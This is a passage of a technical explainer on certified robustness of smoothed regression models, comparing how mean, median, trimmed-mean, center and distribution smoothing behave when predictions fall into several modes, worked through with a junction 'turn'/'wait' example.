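Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j)(1 − q)ʲ qⁿ⁻ʲ,

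where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n.

For the "wait" mode on its own, suppose the user accepts outputs from 2.44 to 3.56. A noisy run falls in this interval with probability 0.937, and after an attack with r/σ = 0.5, the shift bound still guarantees 0.849. With 30 runs, the smoothed output is inside with at least the following probability:

| Fraction trimmed at each end (α) | Outputs discarded at each end | Guaranteed probability |
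|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.316 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.844 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 0.990 |

The figure for the plain mean, 0.849³⁰ or about 0.007, is the probability that all 30 outputs fall inside the interval. It assumes the worst case, where a single output outside the interval is enough to push the mean outside it. On the unaltered input, the mean of 30 outputs from this Gaussian would almost never fall outside the interval. The certificate cannot use this fact because it is based only on how many outputs fall outside the interval, not on how far outside they are.

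Trimming too little gives a weaker guarantee than not smoothing at all. Even at α = 0.2, the guarantee is 0.844, slightly below the 0.849 of a single run. For trimming to help, α must generally be somewhat larger than the share of runs that fall outside. For 50 runs with q = 0.9, Rekavandi and colleagues calculate that trimming helps once α reaches 0.136, and that α = 0.2 raises the guarantee to 0.99.

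The certified radius depends on q\*, the smallest single-run probability for which the sum reaches P. It equals σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q\*)), the RS-Reg formula with q\* in place of P. With P = 0.8, 10 runs and 4 discarded at each end, q\* is about 0.67. The base model can therefore be wrong about a third of the time, and the radius is about 0.39σ larger than for a single run. Figueiredo and colleagues later used the same kind of guarantee, that the output stays in a chosen set with high probability, for clustered α-smoothing.

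The experiments followed the earlier design. On a similar function of two variables, with P = 0.8 and σ = 0.15, trimming gave larger radii than a single run, and α = 0.49 gave larger radii than α = 0.35. Rekavandi and colleagues then applied random changes to the input within the certified radius. With α = 0.35 and five noisy runs per prediction, the output was acceptable almost every time. This is a mild test because no attacker chose the changes.

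For DSAC*, they used three outdoor scenes with different settings, all with 10 noisy copies and α = 0.35:

| Scene | Images | Tolerance | P | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Court | 760 | 5 m | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| King's College | 343 | 1 m | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| St Mary's Church | 530 | 5 m | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In every scene, α-smoothing gave a lower certified median error than the base model at all radii tested. In Great Court, where RS-Reg needed the discount, α-smoothing gave almost the same results with the original tolerance. Some images received no certificate, typically because of poor lighting, an awkward viewpoint or an object blocking the view.

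In further tests on 50 images, using 20 or 30 noisy copies instead of 10 made little difference. Trimming more outputs increased the certified radii and lowered the mean error, but slightly raised the median error at small radii because the average then used fewer outputs.

The confidence level in these experiments was only 75%, far below the 99.9% usual for classifiers. Rekavandi and colleagues estimated p_A from 100 runs per image. Even if all 100 runs give acceptable outputs, the largest possible radius in Great Court is about 0.088 at 75% confidence and would be 0.053 at 99.9%. More runs could make up for this reduction but would require more computation per image.

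### Using variance and slope

In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) criticise RS-Reg and α-smoothing on two grounds. The methods sort outputs into acceptable and unacceptable, which discards information about how the output varies. Both methods also centre the accepted region on the correct answer or the base model's output, although the user acts on the smoothed prediction. Moving the centre to the smoothed prediction would invalidate the proofs, because that prediction is itself estimated from random runs.

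Zhang and Frank therefore certify that the smoothed mean g stays within a tolerance of its own value on the unaltered input. Their simplest certificate needs only the variance C of the outputs under noise. An outlier can move a mean without limit only if the variance is also unlimited. The change g(x + δ) − g(x) is the average of (f − g(x)) multiplied by (the density ratio − 1), where the density ratio compares the shifted noise with the original. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, such an average is at most the product of the two standard deviations, which gives

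|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ √C · √(exp(r²/σ²) − 1).

For the "wait" mode, √C is 0.3, and with r/σ = 0.5 the mean can move by at most 0.16. The certified interval is 2.84 to 3.16, almost the same as for the median. The earlier formula for the mean, with outputs limited to between −10 and 10, gave −0.9 to 6.2. Most of that width came from not accounting for how closely the outputs agree.

A tighter certificate also uses the gradient G of the smoothed model, which measures how steeply its output rises in the steepest direction. Part of the variance comes from this steady slope, and it amounts to σ²‖G‖². The slope can move the output by at most r‖G‖, and only the rest of the variance needs a worst-case allowance:

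|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ r‖G‖ + √(C − σ²‖G‖²) · √(exp(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ²).

If the base model is linear near the input, the slope accounts for all the variance and the limit in the example is 0.15, but the limit falls to 0.055 if the smoothed model is flat at the input. The most damaging attack points along the gradient, so the formula needs only the gradient's length. Users can estimate this length from the same noisy runs, without access to the model's internals. If the outputs also have known bounds, a numerical calculation gives a tighter limit.

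Zhang and Frank compared their certificates with α-smoothing on two image tasks, using 100 test images for each. In one, a network estimates the angle of a rotated handwritten digit, and in the other, the age of a person from a photograph of their face. For each method they chose the settings with the largest average radius:

| Task | Tolerance | α-smoothing | Variance and output limits | Variance, slope and output limits |
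|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit angle | 10° | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.210 |
| Age | 6 years | 0.817 | 1.651 | 2.152 |

The slope made a large difference on the digits, where variance alone did worse than α-smoothing. The full method gave a larger radius than α-smoothing on 94 of the 100 digits and 76 of the 100 faces. α-smoothing certified nothing on 59 of the faces, or on any digit once σ reached 0.5. It works only if more than half of the noisy outputs fall within the tolerance, and heavy noise spreads them too widely, although their mean can still be stable.

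Zhang and Frank also measured the percentage of digits for which the predicted angle was both within 10° of the true angle and certified at a given radius. At a radius of 0.15, this was 95% for their full method and 39% for α-smoothing. At 0.05, it was 95% and 80%.

The two guarantees are not quite equivalent. Both used 0.9, but for α-smoothing this was the probability that an output is acceptable, while for Zhang and Frank it was the statistical confidence in the certificate. Zhang and Frank's confidence intervals for the variance and the slope also rely on an approximation that becomes exact only with infinitely many runs. They report that it is very accurate from about 10,000 runs, but the age experiment used 5,000.

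Zhang and Frank also attacked the smoothed digit model at σ = 0.5 to see how far the certificates could be from the true limits. For 82 of the 100 images, the attack found a change that moved the prediction by more than 10°, and this change was on average 3.4 times as long as the certified radius. For the other 18, it found none up to a length of 5.0. But on two images, the attack succeeded with a change shorter than the certified radius, in one case only 39% as long. Zhang and Frank attribute this to estimation error and note that a 2% failure rate is below the 5% that their confidence level allows. That rate is still twenty times the 0.1% that classifiers' certificates usually allow. A safety-critical system would therefore need more runs and stricter confidence limits, and its certified radii would be smaller.

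## Why can averaging over noise produce an answer the model considers impossible?

The "wait" mode alone was a convenient example for regression certificates because its mean, 3, is also its most likely output. Adding the "turn" mode moves the mean to 0.6, a value the model almost never predicts. The certificate for the mean still holds, but it now guarantees that an implausible answer is stable.

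### The mean of several modes

Suppose a model's outputs fall into M modes, and mode m has probability π_m and centre μ_m. The mean of all the outputs is

π₁μ₁ + π₂μ₂ + … + π_M μ_M.

With two modes, the mean lies on the straight line between their centres. Its distance from each centre is the distance between the centres multiplied by the probability of the other mode. The mean falls at that point regardless of how often the model predicts anything near it.

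If the set of acceptable outputs is convex, with no gaps or dents, the mean of acceptable outputs is also acceptable. For example, all positions within 5 m of a target form a convex set. The safe paths around an obstacle do not form a convex set, because a car can pass 3 m to the left or 3 m to the right, but the path halfway between runs through the obstacle.

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) describes this failure in a racing car that learns from an expert who sometimes steers left and sometimes right around an obstacle. The learner's behaviour follows a single bell curve of fixed width, which settles between the two modes, so the car drives into the obstacle. Figueiredo and colleagues point out that smoothing can cause the same failure in a drone that could fly past an obstacle on either side, because the mean of the two commands often sends the drone straight at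 the obstacle.

At the junction, suppose that after three seconds a turning car has moved 15 m and a waiting car is still at the stop line. If the probability of turning is 0.4 and of waiting is 0.6, the mean position is 6 m past the line, possibly in the path of the oncoming car. Schumann and colleagues used a plain mean like this over 20 noisy copies to smooth forecasts from models that predict several possible paths. Object detectors have a similar problem. If noisy copies of a photograph produce two different boxes, their average is a third box that may frame neither object. Chiang and colleagues gave this as a reason to avoid the mean.

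### An older problem in training networks

Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, described the same problem in the training of neural networks. Developers usually train a regressor to minimise the squared difference between its answer and the correct one. If the correct answer y varies for the same input, the expected squared error of an answer a is

E[(y − a)²] = Var(y) + (a − E[y])².

The first term does not depend on a, and the second is zero when a is the mean. A flexible network with enough data therefore learns the mean, even if the mean of several correct answers is not itself correct.

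Bishop's main example is a robot arm with two links, of lengths 0.8 and 0.2. The network receives a target position for the hand and must return the two joint angles. The arm can reach many positions in two ways, with the elbow up or down. These two solutions bend the elbow by the same amount in opposite directions, so their average is a straight arm. If each solution bends the elbow by 60°, the hand should be 0.917 from the base, but the averaged angles put it at 1.0.

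On 1,000 test positions, the best ordinary network had a root-mean-square error of 0.0578. Networks with 5 to 30 hidden units performed about equally well. A mixture density network, which Bishop introduced to solve this problem, reduced the error to 0.0053. It returns the centres, widths and probabilities of several bell curves instead of a single answer, so it can represent both positions of the elbow.

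Bishop also notes that the mean of such a mixture is the same function that an ordinary network learns by minimizing squared error. Smoothing a stochastic predictor with the mean therefore loses the advantage of a model that can represent several outcomes, because it reduces the output to roughly what a simple regressor would have returned.

### Two sources of modes

The modes in a set of noisy outputs can come from the predictor's own randomness or from a jump in a regressor that returns a single value. When they come from the predictor's randomness, they are present even on the clean input, so averaging many runs of the two-mode example gives 0.6 without any input noise, and reducing σ does not help.

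When a regressor's output jumps at a boundary, the smoothing noise itself creates the second mode. Suppose the output jumps from −3 to +3, and the input lies 0.25σ from the boundary on the +3 side. The regressor returns +3, a plausible answer, on the clean input, but enough noisy copies cross the boundary to bring the smoothed output down to about 0.6.

The smoothed output is −3 + 6Φ(d/σ), where d is the input's distance from the boundary, negative on the −3 side. It rises gradually from −3 to +3 as the input crosses the boundary. In a band about 2σ wide around the boundary, it is more than 0.9 away from both values the regressor can return. A smaller σ narrows this band, but the certified radius for a given split of the outputs between −3 and +3 shrinks in proportion.

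Any method that returns a single answer has difficulty near a boundary between inputs where the answer is "turn" and inputs where it is "wait". If the answer changes continuously with the input, it must pass through the gap between the two. Otherwise, it must jump. Bishop plotted the centre of the most probable bell curve for each input in a simple test problem. Every answer was accurate, but the plot jumped wherever a different bell curve became the most probable. Near a jump, a tiny change to the input produces a completely different answer, which is what smoothing is supposed to prevent.

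### The two-mode example in numbers

In the two-mode example, the mean is 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 3 = 0.6. The mean lies 2.4 from the centre of the "wait" mode, which is eight of that mode's standard deviations, and 3.6 from the centre of the "turn" mode. The density at 0.6 is about 10⁻¹⁴ times the density at the centre of the "wait" mode.

The variance of the outputs is the variance within each mode plus the variance caused by the gap:

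0.3² + 0.4 × 0.6 × 6² = 0.09 + 8.64 = 8.73.

The standard deviation of a single output is therefore about 2.95, and the standard deviation of the mean of 30 outputs is 2.95/√30, or about 0.54. Nearly all of this variation comes from how many runs land in each mode. Each run that changes from "turn" to "wait" raises the average by about 0.2.

More runs make the result worse. The following table counts an average as inside a mode if it is within 0.9, or three standard deviations, of the mode's centre:

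| Runs averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Probability that the average is inside a mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.95 | 99.7% |
| 2 | 2.09 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 5% |
| 30 | 0.54 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.30 | below 0.0001% |

A single run nearly always gives a plausible prediction. Two runs disagree 48% of the time, and their average is then near zero. With 30 runs, about 26 must predict "wait" for the average to reach that mode. Figueiredo and colleagues observe that extra samples concentrate the result tightly around the mean, which separates it even more clearly from the modes. Even a perfect estimate of the mean lies in the gap between the modes, so sampling error cannot explain the implausible answer.

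### A valid certificate for an implausible answer

Suppose the outputs must lie between −4 and 4. Only about 0.04% of the mixture falls outside these limits, so clipping it there leaves the mean at 0.6. On a scale from 0 to 1, this mean is (0.6 + 4)/8 = 0.575, and Φ⁻¹(0.575) is about 0.189. With r/σ = 0.5, the certificate for the mean of bounded outputs gives

lower limit: −4 + 8Φ(0.189 − 0.5) ≈ −0.98

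upper limit: −4 + 8Φ(0.189 + 0.5) ≈ 2.04.

The certificate correctly guarantees that no attack within the radius can move the smoothed output outside this interval, but the interval lies entirely between the two modes. The base model's output falls in the interval only about 0.04% of the time on the unaltered input, and the shift bound implies that an attack within the radius can raise this to at most about 0.2%. The smoothed model's answer is therefore one that the base model is very unlikely to produce, on the original input and on every altered input the certificate covers.

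A tighter certificate would not help. If an attack can change the probabilities of the modes but not their positions, the probability of "wait" stays between about 0.40 and 0.77, and the mean stays between about −0.58 and 1.65. This range is narrower but still in the gap. The variance-based certificate from Zhang and Frank gives 0.6 ± 1.57, which is also in the gap.

The second mode also makes the certified radius much smaller. For a tolerance of ε and an output variance of C, rearranging Zhang and Frank's variance-based limit gives the radius

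R = σ√(ln(1 + ε²/C)).

With a tolerance of 0.9, the "wait" mode alone has a variance of 0.09 and a certified radius of 1.52σ. Averaging over both modes gives the user a worse answer and raises the variance to 8.73, which reduces the radius to 0.30σ.

Whether a certificate reveals the problem depends on its centre. Suppose a user of RS-Reg accepts only outputs in the "wait" mode and requires a probability of 0.8. Only 60% of runs are acceptable, so a single run gets no certificate, and the user learns that something is wrong. Zhang and Frank's guarantee is centred on the smoothed prediction, so it gives a positive radius wherever that prediction lies, and the user gets no warning.

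A large radius is therefore not evidence that the answer is plausible. One of Zhang and Frank's test functions has two flat levels separated by a narrow transition, much like a regressor with a jump. At ten test points and a tolerance of 0.2, their certificate had an average radius of 0.241, compared with 0.102 for α-smoothing. They chose the noise level σ that gave the largest average radius. For their method, this was 0.5, the highest of the three they tried. More noise also widens the region around a jump where the mean falls between the two levels, so choosing σ by radius alone can make implausible answers more common.

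### When the mean is adequate

The obvious defence of the mean is that no other single answer has a lower expected squared error. This is true in the two-mode example too, but other measures give a different picture:

| Answer | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute error | Probability that the outcome is within 1 of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (mean) | 2.95 | 2.88 | about one in a million |
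| 3 (centre of "wait") | 3.81 | 2.54 | 60% |
| −3 (centre of "turn") | 4.66 | 3.70 | 40% |

Squared error favours the mean because it penalises large misses heavily. The mean is never wrong by much more than 4, whereas an answer of 3 is wrong by about 6 whenever the driver turns. But the mean is almost never right, and squared error is a poor measure of how bad a mistake is at a junction, where an answer halfway between two safe outcomes may be worse than either.

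The mean is the right answer when the user needs an expected value. Suppose a driver turns at once with probability 0.4, which delays them by 2 seconds, and otherwise waits, which delays them by 7. The mean delay is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 5 seconds. No driver is delayed by 5 seconds, but a traffic planner can multiply the mean by 1,000 drivers to predict a total delay of 5,000 seconds. A certificate for this mean is useful because it limits how far an attack can distort the total. Averaging also works for labels coded as 0 and 1, since the result is a probability. Bishop uses this to explain why squared error suits classification better than multi-valued regression.

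The mean is also adequate when the modes are close together. If the centres were at −0.3 and +0.3, with the same spread and probabilities as before, the two bell curves would merge into one. The mean would be 0.06, where the density is 94% of its highest value.

The mean can also stay inside one mode if that mode is probable enough. With centres at −3 and +3, the mean is within 0.9 of the "wait" centre if "wait" has probability at least 0.85. For the mean to stay there under every attack with r/σ = 0.5 that leaves the modes in place, the probability before the attack must be at least about 0.94.

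Reporting the variance along with the mean does not distinguish these situations. A single bell curve with the same mean and variance as the two-mode example would have 49% of its probability between −2 and 2, where the model has 0.04%. A user who sees only the mean and variance could reasonably conclude that 0.6 is a typical outcome.

Separate modes may be less common in practice than this discussion suggests. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, studied robot controllers that learn from demonstrations and generate actions at random. They replaced each random action with the average of 64 samples and measured how often the robot completed its task:

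| Simulated task | Random action | Average of 64 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen tasks | 99% | 97% |
| Hanging a tool | 80% | 76% |

Averaging should have done far more damage if the actions had formed distinct modes. Pan and colleagues also sampled actions in situations chosen to be ambiguous, such as a block that could be pushed equally well from the left or the right, and still found a single cluster. They attribute this to having few demonstrations and many numbers in each observation, so the demonstrations rarely contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. The controller learns to switch quickly from one action to another as the observation changes.

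This is good evidence that averaging over a model's own randomness is often harmless. It is weaker evidence for randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the observation, because Pan and colleagues kept the observation fixed while they averaged. A controller that switches quickly between actions behaves like the regressor with a jump. Noisy copies of an observation can fall on both sides of the switch, and the average of the resulting actions may be one that the controller would not choose on either side.

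Jia, An and colleagues (2026) found in *MARS Policy* that the need for several modes varies within a task. In their navigation example, a robot can take several routes at a junction, but most of the journey has only one sensible direction. A controller without randomness sometimes hit obstacles because it averaged the routes. Their controller learns to add randomness mainly where the demonstrations diverge. In four real-world tasks, it improved the average success rate by 16.67% over a controller that always starts from random noise, and took 83.20% less time to compute an action.

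The mean may therefore be adequate for most of a journey and fail at the few points where the choice matters most. These failures can be hidden in an average error over the whole journey. Jia and colleagues look for such points by finding recorded situations with similar recent movements and measuring how much the next actions differ. A user of smoothing could run the same check to see where averaging is risky, although a large difference can also come from one wide mode, for which the mean is a reasonable answer.

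## Do medians, trimming or smallest balls avoid the problem?

Every output influences the mean, so a minority mode on the far side of a gap can pull the mean into the gap. The median, the trimmed mean and a method called center smoothing ignore some of the outputs, which often keeps the answer inside a mode in the two-mode example. But the answer then represents only that mode, and an attack can switch it to the other mode unless the chosen mode has a large majority.

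### The median with two modes

In the two-mode example, the median is about 2.71. The lower mode, "turn", has 40% of the probability, so reaching 50% takes another 10% from "wait", which is a sixth of that mode's 60%. The median is therefore the value that a sixth of the "wait" outputs fall below. It is a plausible output, about one standard deviation below the centre of the "wait" mode.

When the modes are well separated, the median lies in the gap between them only if they are almost equally probable. For the median to be more than 0.9 from both centres, the probability of "wait" would have to be between 0.4993 and 0.5007.

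A median of a few runs is less reliable. With 30 runs, the median is the average of the 15th and 16th outputs, so it is near zero if the runs split evenly. An even split happens 7.8% of the time, and most of the runs predict "turn" another 9.7% of the time. An odd number of runs prevents ties, but the majority can still be wrong.

The certificate for the median is less useful than the median itself. At r/σ = 0.5, it guarantees only that the median stays between the 30.9% and 69.1% quantiles. The lower quantile is in the "turn" mode, so the certified interval runs from −2.78 to 2.99, compared with 2.85 to 3.15 for the "wait" mode alone.

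This interval is wide because an attack can move the median from one mode to the other. The attack can raise the probability of "turn" from 0.4 to as much as Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.4) + r/σ), which exceeds one half once r/σ is above 0.253, so the median can then jump to the "turn" mode. For the regressor with a jump, this happens whenever an attack carries the input across the boundary, because "turn" then has the majority.

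The majority vote between "turn" and "wait" has the same certified radius as the median. With two separated modes, the median is in effect a majority vote that also returns a position within the winning mode.

The mean had a narrower certified interval, −0.98 to 2.04, but all of it lay in the gap.

### The median in several dimensions

When a model outputs a single number, percentile smoothing, which includes the median, always returns a value the model can produce. Chiang and colleagues state that it always gives a "realizable output" of the base model, and that if a detector predicts two distinct boxes, the median selects one of them. But they take the median of each coordinate separately, so the resulting box may be one the model never predicts.

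Suppose three cars meet at a crossing with room for only two of them. Each coordinate of the output describes one car, with 1 for going and 0 for waiting. The model gives equal probability to three outcomes, in each of which a different car waits:

(0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0).

Each car goes in two of the three outcomes, so the median of every coordinate is 1. The combined answer is (1, 1, 1), in which all three cars go and collide. It is a distance of 1 from every mode. The mean, (⅔, ⅔, ⅔), is 0.82 from each of them, so here the median is further than the mean from anything the model predicts.

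The certificate does not show the problem. The median of a coordinate stays near 1 until an attack raises the probability that its car waits from one third to one half, and the attack must have size at least 0.43σ to do that. For any smaller attack, the certificate guarantees that the smoothed model will still predict the collision.

This failure requires at least three modes. If one mode holds more than half of the probability, it holds the majority in every coordinate, so each median falls within that mode's range. The combined answer is therefore inside the smallest box around the mode. That is good enough if the mode is compact, but if the mode is long and curved, part of the box may be empty.

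### The trimmed mean

α-smoothing averages the outputs that remain after trimming, so it can still mix modes. Figueiredo and colleagues noticed that its predictions then cluster at a few evenly spaced values, an effect they call quantization. They explain it using the same two-mode mixture, with N = 30 runs and α = 0.4.

Trimming removes the 12 lowest and the 12 highest outputs, which leaves six. Let K be the number of "turn" outputs, which are the K lowest. If K is 12 or less, trimming removes them all, and the six remaining outputs are all "wait". If K is 13, one "turn" and five "wait" outputs remain, so their average is about (−3 + 5 × 3)/6 = 2. Each further "turn" output lowers the average by 1, until at K = 18 all six remaining outputs are "turn".

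K follows a binomial distribution with 30 trials and probability 0.4, so the probability of each level is as follows:

| Runs that predict "turn" (K) | "Turn" outputs among the six survivors | Level | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | 0 | 3 | 57.8% |
| 13 | 1 | 2 | 13.6% |
| 14 | 2 | 1 | 11.0% |
| 15 | 3 | 0 | 7.8% |
| 16 | 4 | −1 | 4.9% |
| 17 | 5 | −2 | 2.7% |
| 18 or more | 6 | −3 | 2.1% |

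The five levels between the modes are implausible, and they account for 40.0% of predictions. This is still a large improvement on the plain mean of 30 runs, which falls outside both modes 99.8% of the time.

These levels apply to modes with no spread. With a standard deviation of 0.3, trimming removes the outer side of each mode, so the remaining predictions tend to come from the side that faces the gap. This moves the outermost levels inwards by about 0.22 and leaves the middle one at zero. Figueiredo and colleagues simulated 20,000 predictions, and the peaks closely matched the calculated positions and probabilities.

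In general, if M outputs survive, there are M + 1 levels at intervals of 6/M. Changing α changes both the number of levels and how often the survivors come from both modes:

| α | Outputs averaged | All from "wait" | From both modes | All from "turn" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 | 1.7% | 98.3% | below 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 12 | 17.6% | 82.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 6 | 57.8% | 40.0% | 2.1% |
| 0.49 | 2 | 82.5% | 7.8% | 9.7% |

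Some mixtures are plausible. At α = 0.2, the average of one "turn" output and 17 "wait" outputs is still inside the "wait" mode. But trimming less generally brings the result closer to the plain mean, while trimming more brings it closer to the median, which usually avoids the gap by dropping the "turn" mode.

More runs do not reliably help either. If α is less than the probability of the smaller mode, adding runs replaces the separate levels with a single tight peak in the gap, much as it does for the plain mean. The peak is at about 1.0 for α = 0.2 and 1.4 for α = 0.3.

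At α = 0.4, trimming removes exactly the probability of the "turn" mode, so with enough runs the average settles inside the "wait" mode, at about 2.67. This happens slowly, and with 300 runs about a fifth of predictions are still in the gap. It is also fragile, because an attack of only 0.13σ can raise the probability of "turn" to 0.45, which moves the peak to about 1.4. Since the smaller of two modes can have a probability of up to one half, no α below one half is safe in every case.

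The α values used in published experiments could easily cause this problem. Zhang and Frank tested α-smoothing with α = 0.49 and 500 runs, and with α = 0.35 and 200 runs, and kept whichever performed better at each noise level. The 0.49 setting was best at the lowest noise level, but 0.35 was sometimes better at higher ones. In the two-mode example, the 0.49 setting would almost always return a "wait" output, while the 0.35 setting would mix the modes about nine times in ten. A user who chooses α by certified radius alone could therefore end up with a setting that mixes modes.

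If the user accepts only "wait" outputs, the α-smoothing guarantee is low enough to reveal the problem. With 30 runs and α = 0.4, it guarantees only about a 58% probability of an acceptable answer on the unaltered input, and about 2% after an attack with r/σ = 0.5. Accepting both modes doesn't solve this, because Rekavandi and colleagues require the accepted region to be convex. A convex region that contains both modes also contains the gap between them, so an answer of zero would count as a success.

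### Center smoothing

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) compares whole outputs instead of working coordinate by coordinate. It needs only a measure of distance between outputs, so it also applies to images and to regions of a photograph. The smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the probability of the noisy outputs. A ball is the set of all outputs within a given distance of its centre, which for single numbers is an interval.

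The certificate limits how far the centre can move. Let c be the centre for the original input and c′ the centre after an attack. Choose R large enough that, after any attack of length up to r, the ball of radius R around c still holds more than half of the probability. The smallest ball after the attack, centred at c′, holds at least half. These probabilities add up to more than 1, so the two balls overlap.

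The ball around c′ also has a radius of at most R. It is the smallest ball that holds half of the probability after the attack, and the ball around c is already large enough to do so. Going from c to an output in the overlap and from there to c′ therefore covers a distance of at most R + R, so

d(c, c′) ≤ 2R.

By the shift bound, R must be large enough that the ball around c holds at least Φ(r/σ) of the probability before an attack, so that it still holds at least half afterwards. At r/σ = 0.5 this is 69.1%, the same percentage as for the upper limit of the median.

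Finding the exact smallest ball can be extremely slow, so Kumar and Goldstein approximate it. They run the base model on n noisy copies and return the output with the smallest median distance to the others. A ball centered on this output needs at most twice the radius of the smallest ball, because any two outputs in a ball of radius ρ are at most 2ρ apart. The approximation raises the limit on movement from 2R to 3R.

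They then check on a fresh batch of n outputs that the ball holds close to half the probability, and abstain if it does not. To certify the answer, they measure its distance to another m outputs and take a high quantile of those distances as R. This quantile includes a margin for sampling error, and the whole certificate holds with 99% confidence.

### What center smoothing certified

Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on 50 examples per task, with attacks one to two times the size of the noise level. Each example took one to three minutes. They report medians, so at least half of the examples did as well as the reported figure or better.

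For face detection, they smoothed a ready-made detector, MTCNN, and measured the distance between two boxes as one minus their overlap, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. With r/σ = 2 and attacks of length 0.1 to 0.5, the certified distance stayed below 0.2, so an attack could not reduce the overlap with the original smoothed box below 80%. The smoothed boxes also almost coincided with the base model's.

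They also smoothed BigGAN, a network that turns 128 numbers into an image, and used a perceptual distance that compares how another neural network responds to two images. Because this distance uses squared differences, the distance between two images can be greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Allowing for this raises the limit on movement from 3R to 10R. The smoothed images looked much like the originals, but the certified distance grew quickly even though the attacks were no longer than 0.05.

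Further tests used networks that compress and restore small images or reconstruct them from partial measurements. In Euclidean distance, center smoothing's certified limits were lower than the limits from an earlier guarantee for mean smoothing, which were 19.04 for handwritten digits and 37.69 for colour images. The comparison favours center smoothing because the earlier guarantee covers every input at once, while center smoothing uses the outputs near one particular input. Training the base model on noisy images improved both the smoothed outputs and their certificates.

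These experiments don't test how the method handles several modes. With the margins that Kumar and Goldstein used, the certified ball must contain at least 87% of the probability at r/σ = 1 and 98.3% at r/σ = 2. For the face detector, sampling error raises the requirement at r/σ = 2 to 99.95%. A certified distance below 0.2 then means that nearly all the noisy boxes overlapped the smoothed one by more than 93%, so the detector's output evidently had only one mode on those images.

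### The smallest ball with several modes

In the two-mode example, the smallest interval that holds half of the probability is centred at 3 and extends 0.41 to either side. Center smoothing therefore returns 3, the exact centre of the "wait" mode, which is slightly better than the median of 2.71. The approximate version returns a sampled output close to 3.

The certificate is much weaker than the median's:

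| r/σ | The median, initially 2.71, stays between | Center smoothing, initially 3.00, moves by at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.62 and 2.78 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 2.45 and 2.84 | 1.27 |
| 0.3 | −2.49 and 2.90 | 10.98 |
| 0.5 | −2.78 and 2.99 | 11.55 |

Both certificates expand abruptly at r/σ = 0.253. Beyond this point, the ball around 3 must contain more than the 60% of the probability that belongs to "wait", so it has to extend across the gap between the modes. A limit of 11.55 is useless when the modes are only 6 apart. With the margins from the experiments, the jump comes earlier, at r/σ of about 0.13.

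The median does better here because it uses the order of the numbers as well as their distances. Center smoothing lacks this advantage because it is designed to work with outputs that have no natural order.

If no mode holds half of the probability, the smallest ball has to span several modes. Among the three outcomes at the crossing, the best ball covers two and is centred halfway between them, for instance at (½, ½, 1), which is not an outcome the model predicts. The approximate version returns an actual output, but all three outcomes are equally good candidates, so the choice between them is random. The certificate does not distinguish them either, because its ball has to reach at least one other outcome.

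The smallest ball can exclude the most probable mode. Suppose the outputs are −3 with probability 0.4, 3 with probability 0.3 and 5 with probability 0.3. The smallest interval that holds half of the probability runs from 3 to 5, so the exact method returns 4, which is never an output. The approximate method returns 3 or 5. A vote between the three modes would choose −3. Center smoothing favours modes that are close together, which makes sense if 3 and 5 are nearly the same answer but not if they require different actions.

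### Choosing one mode or keeping them all

A robust aggregator can at best select one mode. To preserve both, it would have to report that the driver may turn, with probability 0.4, or wait, with probability 0.6. An answer of 2.71 or 3 does not contain this information, and more runs do not restore it.

Selecting one mode is enough when any mode would do. Bishop's robot arm can reach its target with the elbow up or down, so the controller needs only one solution. A drone that can pass an obstacle on either side also needs only one route, but it has to keep to that route. If the two routes are almost equally probable, small changes in the drone's position can switch the selected route from one moment to the next.

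It is also enough when the smaller modes are mistakes. If a few noisy copies of a photograph make a detector draw a box around the wrong object, the user wants to discard that box. Figueiredo and colleagues note that some defences for language models cluster the noisy outputs and drop the small clusters, on the grounds that adversarial outputs often end up there.

Even then, as in a vote between labels, the selected mode needs a clear majority for its certificate to be useful.

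Selecting one mode can be dangerous at the junction. An automated car that is told only that the other driver will wait may drive on, although the model gives a 40% chance that the driver will turn across its path. The car has to plan for both possibilities. Figueiredo and colleagues therefore argue that safety-critical predictors cannot simply discard small clusters.

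## Can the whole output distribution be smoothed instead of a single value?

Smoothing loses modes when the aggregator reduces many noisy outputs to one answer. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) omits that step. The paper deals with forecasts of quantities such as electricity demand, where users want a range of possible values with their probabilities. Its smoothed model returns the noisy outputs themselves, so in the two-mode example about 40% of the returned values are near −3 ("turn") and about 60% are near +3 ("wait").

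### Keeping the draws

The input is a series of T past values, and the forecast covers several future steps. The algorithm repeats three steps n times:

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise of level σ to every past value.
2. Run the base model on the noisy series.
3. Draw one possible future from the model's output distribution and store it.

The n stored futures are the prediction. Yoon and colleagues used 100 of them.

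To describe the result mathematically, let F_x(y) be the probability that the base model's output on input x is at most y. This is the cumulative distribution function of the output. The smoothed version is

G(y) = E[F_{x+ε}(y)],

where ε is the noise. This is still an average, but it averages probabilities and leaves the outputs alone. In the two-mode example, G rises to 0.4 around −3, stays flat across the gap, and rises to 1 around +3. The smoothed distribution can have probability in the gap only if the base model predicts such values on some of the noisy inputs.

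Taking 1,000 draws instead of 100 gives a more precise picture of the same two modes, whereas more draws made the plain mean worse. Because the algorithm stores whole futures, it also preserves the connections between steps, so a car that has begun to turn after one second is still turning after two.

Each draw from the smoothed distribution is one run of the base model on one noisy input, so this kind of smoothing does not clean up the model's answers. Its benefit is that the smoothed distribution changes only gradually with the input, even where the base model's distribution changes abruptly.

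### Certified ranges for probabilities

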